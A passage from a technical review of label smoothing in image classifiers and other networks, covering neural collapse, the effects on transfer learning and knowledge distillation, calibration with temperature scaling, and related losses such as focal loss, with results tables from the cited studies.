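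Whether smoothing reduces errors depends on the direction of the spread it removes. If the images of two poodle breeds vary along the line between the breeds, reducing that variation leaves fewer images on the wrong side of the boundary. Reducing variation in some other respect, such as the dog's pose, tightens the clusters and raises R² without correcting any errors.

### Neural collapse

Researchers often continue training after a network classifies every training image correctly. The features then tend to settle into a regular pattern, which Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020:

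- The features of each class converge on the mean of that class.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible.
- The output weights of each class line up with its mean.
- The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest.

The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which the angle between any two means, measured from their common center, is the same. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with 120° between means, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The angle is 96.4° for ten classes and barely more than 90° for 1,000.

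This is the triangle in Müller and colleagues' plots, but networks trained with hard targets approach it too. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that hard and smoothed targets have the same best arrangement in the earlier simplified model, where features are free variables and the loss penalises large features and weights. If the classes have equal numbers of images and the features have more dimensions than there are classes, every global minimum is a collapsed simplex.

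The proof relies on the fact that, for a given total gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones, both losses are lowest when all the wrong logits are equal. Both losses are also convex in the logits, and Zhou, You and colleagues show that this leaves no poor local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. The smoothing factor α affects only the size of the simplex. In Guo and colleagues' exact solution, the lengths of the features and weights are proportional to the square root of the gap, so a larger α makes the simplex smaller.

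In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) studied how the labels affect a similar model with squared error. They found that, for any encoding of the labels, the output layer's bias compensates for an offset in the average label, so the result also applies to smoothed labels. Smoothed and hard labels have the same average, 1/K for each class, and differ only in their distance from it, which smoothing multiplies by (1 − α). This fits the view that smoothing changes the scale of the arrangement more than its shape.

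If the best arrangement is the same with and without smoothing, smoothing can only matter because training stops before reaching it. Zhou, You and colleagues tested this with wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, using smoothing with α = 0.1. After 800 epochs, the widest network had come close to collapse under every loss, and test accuracy was largely identical. The losses differed noticeably when the network was narrower or training was shorter. They conclude that one loss outperforms another when the network is too small, or the training too short, to reach the optimum.

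Guo and colleagues measured how quickly networks approach it. One of their measures compares the spread within classes with the spread between them:

NC1 = (1/K) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, used here in place of division. A second measure, NC2, is the distance of the average logits from a perfect simplex. Both measures are zero at full collapse. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another small image dataset) for 800 epochs without data augmentation. With smoothing at α = 0.05, both measures fell faster and ended lower than with hard targets. At the same NC1, smoothing gave a lower NC2, so its classes were more evenly arranged for the same tightness.

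The smoothed loss directly favors equal wrong logits, which produces the even arrangement, whereas hard-target training depends on weight decay to even them out. Guo and colleagues explain the speed by the shape of the loss near its minimum. They prove that in the simplified model, with either the weights or the features held fixed, smoothing lowers the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. Gradient descent moves slowly along gentle directions, so a lower ratio usually means faster convergence. Collapse was weaker at very small and very large values of α but varied little between 0.02 and 0.8.

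After 800 epochs in both studies, Guo and colleagues still found lower test error with smoothing, while Zhou, You and colleagues found almost no difference in their widest network. Zhou, You and colleagues used data augmentation and a larger network, either of which could explain why the results differ. In Guo and colleagues' networks, hard-target training had also not reached the same degree of collapse, so their result does not contradict the theory. Guo and colleagues suggest that the even arrangement of classes improves accuracy and that excessive tightening harms it, but they did not vary the two independently.

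Neural collapse also describes only the training images. Zhou, You and colleagues point to evidence that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way. *CÆNL* (2026) notes that collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the data contain only a weak signal. It also cites recent work on the other arrangements that arise when a network with d features has between d + 2 and 2d classes, too many for a simplex. For a translation model with 512 features, that range ends at 1,024 tokens, far short of 30,000.

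### How smoothing changes the boundary between classes

The simplified model assumes that every image of a class can reach the same point. Beck and colleagues instead assume that the features are fixed, and their analysis of logit regularization shows which boundary a linear classifier then learns.

With two classes, the classifier computes one logit, z = S·x, from features x and weights S, with the sign chosen so that a positive z is correct. Without regularization, if a flat boundary can separate the classes, training moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends only on the examples closest to it. With regularization, each example's loss is lowest at a finite value z*, so every example affects the boundary, including those far from it.

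The classifier cannot usually give all examples a logit of z*, but it can choose the direction and the length of S. Making S longer multiplies the mean μ of the logits and their standard deviation σ by the same factor, so the ratio σ/μ depends only on the direction. If the features follow a normal distribution, the average loss at a given mean rises with the spread. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest σ/μ, and the length then moves the logits close to z*. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936:

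S ∝ Σ⁻¹μ_x

where μ_x is the mean of the features and Σ their covariance. If the features are independent, each one's weight is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. A feature that differs only slightly between the classes but does so consistently can therefore count for more than one that differs a lot but varies widely.

This direction does not depend on α, so introducing a little regularization should change the classifier abruptly, while increasing it further should mainly shorten the weights. Beck and colleagues observed this in simulations, although the plateau was less flat when the data were far from normal. They then fitted a linear classifier to the penultimate-layer features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to distinguish aeroplanes from cats in CIFAR-10. Accuracy jumped when they introduced regularization and then levelled off.

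Another test on the same features magnified only the variation at right angles to the difference between the class means. The unregularized classifier's accuracy fell substantially, while the regularized one was much less affected. Regularization can thus make a classifier less sensitive to variation that does not distinguish the classes, even when it cannot change the features. These tests again used the squared penalty. The theory also does not cover how a deep network's features adapt during training.

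## What is lost for transfer learning and distillation?

Label smoothing makes a network's features less useful for distinguishing classes it was not trained on. It can also make the network a worse teacher for a second network, although researchers disagree about when this happens. Both effects probably occur because smoothing gathers the features of each class into a tight cluster, which leaves less detail about how images of the same class differ.

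### Fixed features and fine-tuning

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task, often ImageNet classification, for another task with less data. In linear transfer, also called a linear probe, the developer replaces the output layer with one for the new classes and trains only that layer, so the features stay fixed. It is called linear because the new layer can only form weighted sums of the existing features. In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training every layer on the new task, so the features can change.

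Kornblith and colleagues tested both on eight image datasets, starting from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight networks for fixed features and three for fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Fixed features, hard targets | Fixed features, smoothed | Fine-tuned, hard targets | Fine-tuned, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 74.6 | 72.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
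| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 | 84.0 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 55.4 | 53.6 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.0 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 63.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 60.3 | 54.8 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 92.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| Oxford Flowers | 94.0 | below 92 | 96.7 | 96.3 |

With fixed features, smoothing lowered accuracy on every dataset except Pets. Inception-v3 showed the same pattern: its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.3% on Cars and rose from 92.2% to 93.0% on Pets. Kornblith and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. They measured AUC, the probability that a scan with a given condition scores higher than a scan without it. On 22,431 held-out scans, smoothing lowered AUC for all five conditions, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

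After fine-tuning, the average accuracy was 86.2% for networks pretrained with hard targets and 86.3% for those pretrained with smoothing, which is not a significant difference. The choice of loss mainly affects the last layers of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers the most. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network therefore loses little accuracy by starting from a smoothed one, but the 0.6-point gain on ImageNet does not carry over.

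Zhou and colleagues, who proposed MaxSup, found a similar result for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. After fine-tuning, DeiT-Small networks pretrained with hard targets had an average overlap of 42.1% between the predicted and true regions, compared with 42.4% for those pretrained with smoothing.

### Why tighter clusters transfer less well

ImageNet has a class for sports cars but no labels for individual models of sports car. The shape of the headlights may vary a lot within that class, and label smoothing encourages the network to remove such variation from its features. A new output layer trained to distinguish two models of sports car then has less information to use.

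Kornblith and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.93 between class separation (R²) and average linear transfer accuracy across the losses they compared, so losses that separated classes more generally transferred worse. Hard targets had the lowest separation and the best transfer. Squared error, which had the highest separation, reached only 15.3% accuracy on Cars.

These losses differ in more than class separation, so the correlation alone does not show that separation is the cause. Comparing different settings of a single loss is more informative. Raising the temperature of the cosine softmax from 0.01 to 0.08 increased both class separation and ImageNet accuracy, but cut linear transfer accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 25.7%.

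Pets is an exception because it shares many of its classes with ImageNet, and tight clusters are an advantage for shared classes. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues reached 71.2% accuracy on Pets without training anything new, by translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into the dataset's breed names.

Smoothing also did not hurt accuracy when only the style of the images changed and the classes stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 21.8% to 22.5% on sketches of ImageNet classes, and from 36.8% to 37.8% on a set that includes paintings and cartoons.

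The results were more mixed with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image using the labels of the training images with the most similar features. Smoothing lowered accuracy on five of the eight datasets but raised it on Birdsnap, SUN397 and Pets. Unlike a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour classifier cannot learn to ignore irrelevant features, so it may benefit when smoothing removes some of them.

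### A larger drop on CIFAR-10

Zhou and colleagues first reported a much larger loss than the 0.8 points in the table above. Linear transfer accuracy from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 fell 6.8 points, from 81.4% with hard targets to 74.6% with smoothing.

Most of the difference comes from how the two groups trained the probe. A probe usually has a penalty on large weights, and the strength of the penalty has to suit the features. Kornblith and colleagues chose it from 45 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁵ for each set of features. Zhou and colleagues searched a narrower range at first. When they repeated the test with the same 45 values, accuracy was 91.7% with hard targets and 90.1% with smoothing, so the drop shrank to 1.6 points. A narrow search may hurt smoothed features more because smoothing tends to make features smaller. The probe then needs larger weights, which the penalty discourages.

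Some of the discrepancy remained after the wider search. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 72.4% to 67.8% on Food and from 91.0% to 84.8% on Flowers, more than twice the losses that Kornblith and colleagues found. One possible reason is stronger smoothing. Kornblith and colleagues kept α close to 0.1, whereas Zhou and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.2 during training in their main ImageNet comparisons. In the repeated test, MaxSup transferred better than label smoothing on all six datasets but worse than hard targets on five of them.

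### How distillation works

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the common form of the method in 2015. In the notation used so far, the loss is

(1 − β) H(q, p) + β H(p_teacher(T), p_student(T))

where q is the hard target and β sets the weight of the teacher's predictions. With β = 1, the student learns from the teacher alone. The temperature T divides all the logits before the softmax, as in temperature scaling for calibration, but here its purpose is to make small probabilities large enough to affect training.

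For example, a teacher might give a handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The difference shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7, which a hard target cannot convey. But both numbers are too small to have much effect on the loss. If these are the only three classes, a temperature of 3 raises them to about 1% and 0.1%.

The differences among a teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes carry information, often called dark knowledge, that label smoothing tends to remove. A teacher that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would give every wrong class the same probability, α/K. The student would then receive the same targets as in ordinary label smoothing, so the teacher would add nothing. A higher temperature could not restore the information, because equal logits remain equal when divided by the same number.

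### Better teachers with worse students

Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small teacher network on digits shifted by up to two pixels, and a narrower student network on unshifted digits only.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's test error | Student's test error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.59% | 0.91% |

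MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the smoothed teacher made 8 fewer errors and its student made 17 more. The experiment replaced dropout with smoothing, so removing dropout may explain part of the difference. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs.

A second experiment tested the effect more thoroughly on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-56 teacher and an AlexNet student that learned only from the teacher's outputs. Müller and colleagues softened those outputs either by training the teacher with hard targets and using temperatures from 1 to 16, or by training it with label smoothing (α from 0.15 to 0.75) and keeping the temperature at 1. For comparison, they trained AlexNet with label smoothing and no teacher.

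*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* compares distillation with label smoothing at equally soft targets. It measures softness by adding up the probability that the teacher gives to wrong classes and multiplying it by K/(K − 1), which gives exactly α for a smoothed label. Every student of a hard-target teacher was more accurate than the AlexNets trained with smoothing alone. Students of smoothed teachers were no better than those AlexNets and sometimes worse, even though the smoothed teachers were more accurate than the hard-target one.

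### An estimate of the lost information

Müller and colleagues also tried to measure how much information smoothing removes. They recorded the difference between the airplane and dog logits for each of 600 training images, 300 of airplanes and 300 of dogs. They then estimated the mutual information between the image and this difference, which measures how much one can tell from the difference about which image produced it.

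Random cropping and flipping gave each image a slightly different value each time. If every image had its own separate range of values, the mutual information would be ln 600, or 6.4 nats. If all the airplanes gave one value and all the dogs another, it would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That is one bit per example, enough to identify only the class, which the label already provides.

The estimate rose quickly at the start of training and then declined slowly, especially with smoothing. Late in training it was slightly above ln 2. This result supports the erasure argument, but the estimate covers only the gap between two logits and leaves out any information in the other eight that a student could use. It also counts any detail that identifies an image, even if that detail would not help a student classify new images.

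### The case for smoothed teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled from ResNet-50 teachers at a temperature of 1, without hard labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Dataset | Network | Hard-target teacher | Smoothed teacher |
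|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Teacher | 76.06 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 student | 71.43 | 71.82 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 student | 76.33 | 77.05 |
| CUB | Teacher | 79.93 | 81.50 |
| CUB | ResNet-18 student | 77.12 | 78.38 |
| CUB | ResNet-50 student | 80.91 | 82.36 |

Shen and colleagues argue that a teacher's accuracy is the main factor in how well its students do. The CUB results fit this, since the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate and its students improved by about as much. On ImageNet, however, the two teachers were almost equally accurate and the students still gained 0.4 and 0.7 points, so something other than the teacher's accuracy must have helped them.

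Their explanation is that erasure matters mostly between classes that are easy to tell apart. For example, a student model gains little from knowing how much a particular image of a poodle resembles a tench. In their plots, smoothing moves the clusters for similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which should make those classes easier to learn.

They also proposed measuring erasure by the average variance of a teacher's probabilities within a class. Smoothing reduced this variance from 0.322 to 0.311 for ResNet-50 and hardly at all for ResNet-18. A long training run with CutMix and hard targets reduced it further, to 0.300. Because the variance depends on squared differences, large probabilities dominate it, and it would barely change if differences between probabilities near 0.0001 were lost.

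The two sides partly describe different things. Shen and colleagues averaged the teacher's predictions over all images of a class and found that the relations between classes survived smoothing. Müller and colleagues looked at how individual images of the same class differ. A smoothed teacher's predictions can still show that one type of poodle resembles another, while revealing little about which individual poodle looks most like a different breed.

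A teacher trained with label smoothing also seems to help a student more than smoothed labels do, at least on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with label smoothing and no teacher, and it reached 69.8% accuracy, two points less than the student of the smoothed teacher. The student's longer training may explain part of this gap.

Smoothing does not always produce a better teacher. Shen and colleagues found that it usually lowered the teacher's accuracy on datasets where some classes have far more images than others. On an unbalanced version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 40.0%. The benefit also shrank as the number of classes grew, from an average of 0.9 points with 100 ImageNet classes to 0.2 points with all 1,000. However, Lukasik and colleagues found that a smoothed teacher helps when labels are noisy.

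### Does temperature explain the disagreement?

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, trace the conflict to the distillation temperature. They distilled at several temperatures from teachers trained with hard targets and with smoothed targets (α = 0.1), and trained the students only on the teacher's outputs. Each table cell gives the student's result with the hard-target teacher, then with the smoothed teacher. Image results are accuracies in per cent, and translation results are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

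| Student | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 71.5 / 71.6 | 71.3 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 66.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.5 / 77.0 | 76.2 / 76.1 | 75.4 / 75.8 |
| ResNet-18, CUB | 80.2 / 80.9 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 78.2 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 82.9 / 83.7 | 82.5 / 83.4 | 82.1 / 82.1 |
| MobileNetV2, CUB | 81.1 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 79.0 |
| English–German translation | 24.9 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 23.4 | 22.0 / 22.1 |

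At T = 1, the smoothed teacher produced the better student in every row. At higher temperatures, its smaller image-classification students fell well behind those of the unsmoothed teacher. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call the cause systematic diffusion. Even a smoothed teacher gives similar classes somewhat more probability than unrelated ones, and a higher temperature brings their probabilities closer to that of the correct class. The student then places similar classes, such as standard and miniature poodles, closer together, which undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues saw as the benefit of smoothing.

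To check this, they measured the distances between class centres in the students' features for ten dog and snake classes. When T rose from 1 to 3, all ten classes moved closer to similar classes, relative to unrelated ones, on the training images. The same happened on the validation images, except for one snake class with the ResNet-50 student.

The softness of the targets may also matter. With 1,000 classes, a teacher that exactly fitted its smoothed targets would give the correct class a probability of 90% at T = 1, 9% at T = 2 and 2% at T = 3. At T = 2, each wrong class would have a probability of about 0.09%, but together they would have 91%, so most of the loss would come from classes about which the teacher provides little information. A small student may not have the capacity to match all these probabilities and still classify well. But Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that the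 smoothness of the targets alone does not determine how well distillation works.

The temperature explanation fits the larger students less well. On ImageNet, raising T from 1 to 3 lowered the ResNet-50 student's accuracy by 1.2 points with the smoothed teacher and 1.1 points with the hard-target one. The student was still slightly more accurate with the smoothed teacher at T = 3, and even at T = 64. In translation, the two teachers' students declined together as T rose. So a high temperature was often harmful with either teacher, and it was much worse with a smoothed teacher only for the smaller image students.

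Temperature can explain only part of what Müller and colleagues found. Their MNIST student matched the teacher's logits directly, which they describe as equivalent to using a high temperature. But their smoothed CIFAR-10 teachers did not help even at T = 1, the setting that Chandrasegaran and colleagues recommend. The CIFAR-10 experiments used much stronger smoothing, up to α = 0.75, and an AlexNet student that smoothing made slightly less accurate even without a teacher. Either could explain the different result.

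The comparison also depends on the temperatures used. Müller and colleagues allowed the hard-target teacher to use higher temperatures, whereas Shen and colleagues kept both teachers at T = 1. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, the smoothed teacher gives better results in five of the six rows, but the difference exceeds 0.2 points only for the ResNet-50 students. For MobileNetV2, the smallest image student, the hard-target teacher at T = 2 is best. The advice to use T = 1 with a smoothed teacher is therefore well supported, but smoothing the teacher does little to help small students, which are the usual reason for distilling a network.

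### What a teacher adds to smoothing

Recent experiments count against the idea that distillation works mainly as a kind of label smoothing, which some researchers have suggested because both methods train on soft targets. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the two on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave similar gains with all the training data, but with less data, distillation made much better use of the available examples.

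Students with similar accuracy can also differ in what they learn. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, reached 60.5% accuracy with hard labels, about the same with distillation and 60.8% with smoothing. Only distillation made the student's predictions more like the teacher's, most clearly on images the student got wrong. This similarity disappeared when the teacher's probabilities were replaced with uniform ones. A student can therefore learn its teacher's mistakes from the same small probabilities that carry useful information.

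*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compared where distillation and label smoothing help during language model pretraining, using a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters. Distillation helped most on tokens that are hard to predict. Label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where the model is most confident, because its benefit is proportional to ln V − H, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the prediction. The paper argues that this contrast refutes the idea that distillation is a form of smoothing. However, the pattern for smoothing was derived from the formula, not measured in a model trained with smoothing. The paper also considers smoothing only as a substitute for a teacher in this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether smoothed training would make a large language model a better or worse teacher.

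Another recent method, *Label Smoothing++*, is designed to keep the relations between classes while softening the targets. Instead of spreading part of the target evenly across classes, the network learns how to distribute it for each class. In the paper's experiments, distillation improved the students of every teacher, and the teacher trained with this method was the most effective. The learned class relations were also useful without the teacher's predictions for individual images. Students trained this way were less accurate than those trained with full distillation, but training took half as long in one test on TinyImageNet.

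*Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) trained teachers to express calibrated uncertainty and used them in existing distillation methods without changing the student or its loss. These teachers were sometimes slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones, but they passed on more about how the classes are related. This agrees with Müller and colleagues' finding that the most accurate teacher is not necessarily the best one. The benefit was limited on datasets with few classes, such as AG News, which has only four news topics and so few relations between classes for a teacher to pass on.

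## Does it make confidence match accuracy?

Label smoothing usually brings an image classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. Dividing a hard-target network's logits by a suitable number after training can often match this improvement. Too much smoothing makes a network underconfident, and the best amount for calibration is often well below the usual 0.1.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be right. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration has to be measured over many predictions. Researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

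A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For N predictions, with n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

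Suppose a network makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 55% right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, an average difference of eight percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

The ECE doesn't show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident in each group. If the network got 65% of the second group right instead of 55%, it would be underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.08. The ECE also depends on the number of bins, because opposite errors can cancel out within a wide bin.

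A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. If ten classes are equally common, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% for every image has an ECE of zero, although it cannot tell the classes apart. Papers therefore often also report the negative log-likelihood, which is the average cross-entropy on test data, or the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the hard target. Both depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

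### Temperature scaling

Hard-target training tends to make the logits too large. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing them all by the same number:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers confidence from 67% to 51%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T after training, usually by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training.

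Müller and colleagues compared this correction with label smoothing. The table gives the ECE on each dataset, with the temperature or smoothing factor in brackets.

| Network and dataset | Hard targets | Hard targets, rescaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |

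The hard-target networks were clearly overconfident without correction. Smoothing removed about five-sixths of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and half of it on ImageNet. Temperature scaling did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and clearly better on ImageNet, although Müller and colleagues had not tuned α extensively for ImageNet.

They found it somewhat surprising that the smoothed networks were calibrated at all, because smoothing clusters the training images so tightly. The features of new images were more spread out, so confidence could still vary on them.

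For calibration alone, the fair comparison is between a smoothed network and a hard-target network with temperature scaling. Comparing smoothing with an unscaled network overstates its value, because temperature scaling requires only fitting a single number on some held-out labels, whereas each new value of α requires another training run. Smoothing may still be worthwhile for its small gain in accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot provide.

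### Why too much smoothing causes underconfidence

With unlimited data, the predictions that minimise cross-entropy with hard targets are perfectly calibrated. If images of a certain kind belong to class k with probability r_k, the average loss over many such images is lowest when the network assigns class k a probability of r_k. Overconfidence arises because a network trained on limited data can fit individual labels too closely.

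With label smoothing, the average loss is lowest at a different prediction:

p_k = (1 − α) r_k + α/K

An ideal network trained with label smoothing would be underconfident. With ten classes and α = 0.1, it would predict 91% for a type of image that always belongs to the same class, and 73% for a type that belongs to one class 80% of the time. Smoothing improves the calibration of real networks when this downward bias offsets the overconfidence from overfitting, and makes calibration worse when the bias is larger than the overconfidence.

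Müller and colleagues' ResNet-56 was most accurate on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.6. At that α, the target probability for the correct class is only 0.46, although the network classified its training images almost perfectly. The α that gives the best accuracy can therefore be far from the one that gives the best calibration.

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Qin, Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one with the best calibration on held-out images. The best α was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.07 on CIFAR-100.

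The difference between the best α for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fits the idea that smoothing offsets existing overconfidence. With hard targets, the network used for both datasets had an ECE of 0.025 on CIFAR-10 and 0.061 on CIFAR-100, so it needed a larger correction on CIFAR-100. Accuracy alone does not predict the best α. The hard-target networks had similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and ImageNet (77.7%), but the best α values differed by a factor of more than three.

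The target also does not directly determine the network's confidence on new images. With α = 0.07 and 100 classes, the target for the correct class is 0.93, far above the network's 79% accuracy. The network can still be well calibrated because it is less confident on many test images than on its training images. One therefore cannot choose α simply by setting the target equal to the expected accuracy.

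### Smoothing some examples more than others

Standard smoothing softens every training label by the same amount, even if the network is overconfident on only some examples. Qin and colleagues looked for those examples by searching for the smallest adversarial change to each image's pixels that made the network choose another class. They sorted the images by the size of this change and divided them into ten equal groups.

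In networks trained with hard targets, confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally larger for images that were easy to attack. These images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence should be low. The ECE was close to zero for the images hardest to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, since predictions on its most easily attacked images were relatively well calibrated.

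Qin and colleagues used this pattern to give each group its own smoothing factor. Their method, which they call adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing, works as follows:

1. Sort the training images and a separate validation set into ten groups each, from the easiest to attack to the hardest.
2. Begin with hard targets, so the target t for the correct class is 1 in every group.
3. After each pass through the training data, measure the average confidence and the accuracy of each validation group.
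4. Change the target of the matching training group to t − η × (confidence − accuracy), where η is a small step size, and keep t above 1/K and no higher than 1.
5. Convert the new target into a smoothing factor, α = (1 − t) × K/(K − 1), and continue training.

For example, if a group has a confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, a step size of 0.005 lowers its target by 0.0005 on each pass. If the gap stayed the same, the target would fall from 1 to 0.9 after 200 passes. Easily attacked images usually have the largest gaps, so they get the softest labels. Grouping the training images by confidence would not work, because a network that has memorised its training set is almost 100% confident on all of them.

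The table gives the ECE in percentage points for a wide ResNet, with standard deviations over four runs where available. The method in the fourth row uses the same updating rule with all images in one group. The ensemble averages the predictions of several hard-target networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 2.49 ± 0.10 | 6.11 ± 0.24 |
| Hard targets, temperature scaling | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 4.26 ± 0.07 |
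| Label smoothing, best α | 1.07 ± 0.09 | 2.76 ± 0.26 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 ± 0.02 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 2.27 ± 0.16 |
| Mixup | 0.78 ± 0.20 | 1.69 ± 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | 2.21 |

Updating α during training made little difference when all images shared the same value. The improvement came from treating the groups differently. It was fairly small on clean images, and Mixup did better on CIFAR-100 without any attacks. The figures for ten groups come from the version of the method that recomputes the attacks during training, which takes more compute. Attacking a hard-target network once beforehand instead raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 2.3 to 2.6 points.

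In Qin and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, ordinary smoothing was clearly better than temperature scaling, which removed less than a third of the calibration error. Temperature scaling may have removed so little because a single temperature cannot correct gaps between confidence and accuracy that vary across confidence levels. Müller and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two methods on the same dataset. Temperature scaling of a network trained on hard targets is therefore a strong baseline, but smoothing sometimes gives better calibration.

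### What happens when both networks are rescaled?

A developer can also apply temperature scaling to a smoothed network. If smoothing has made the network underconfident, a temperature below 1 will raise its confidence. This would seem to combine the accuracy gain from smoothing with good calibration.

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that methods which discourage confident outputs, including label smoothing, improve a network's calibration as trained but leave less room to correct it afterwards. A network trained on hard targets can be better calibrated than one trained with label smoothing once both are rescaled. On this view, overconfidence during training does little harm as long as a later step corrects it.

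Neither table above tests this objection, because both apply temperature scaling only to networks trained with hard targets. They show only that smoothing helps a network that isn't corrected after training.

The objection is plausible because temperature scaling moves all confidences in the same direction. Suppose a smoothed network is 91% confident on easy images and gets 98% right, but is 75% confident on hard images and gets only 60% right. Lowering the temperature T would improve calibration on the easy images and worsen it on the hard ones, while raising T would do the opposite. Smoothing could produce this pattern because it suppresses the correct class's logit even when the network chooses the wrong class. It may also make right predictions harder to separate from wrong ones, a problem temperature scaling isn't designed to correct.

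Averaging the predictions of several networks causes a similar conflict. The networks disagree on some images, so their average prediction is less confident than a typical individual one. This corrects overconfidence, but Qin and colleagues found that when the networks were already well calibrated, it made the average prediction underconfident on clean images. They avoided this by adjusting the smoothing to the confidence of the whole ensemble instead of to each network separately.

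### Other losses that limit confidence

Several other losses also discourage overconfidence, but they differ in which predictions they penalise.

Focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

focal loss = −(1 − p_correct)^γ ln p_correct

With γ = 2, an example whose labelled class is predicted at 50% keeps a quarter of its ordinary loss, and one predicted at 90% keeps a hundredth. Making an already good prediction more confident therefore reduces the loss very little. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss still falls to zero as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, so it weakens the training signal that drives the logits apart but sets no finite target for the gap between them.

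Focal loss can also cause underconfidence. If there are two classes and the more likely one is correct 90% of the time, the average loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the model gives that class a probability of about 69%. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 would give 86% in the same case.

Margin-based label smoothing limits the gaps between logits directly. The term that ordinary smoothing adds to the loss can be written as

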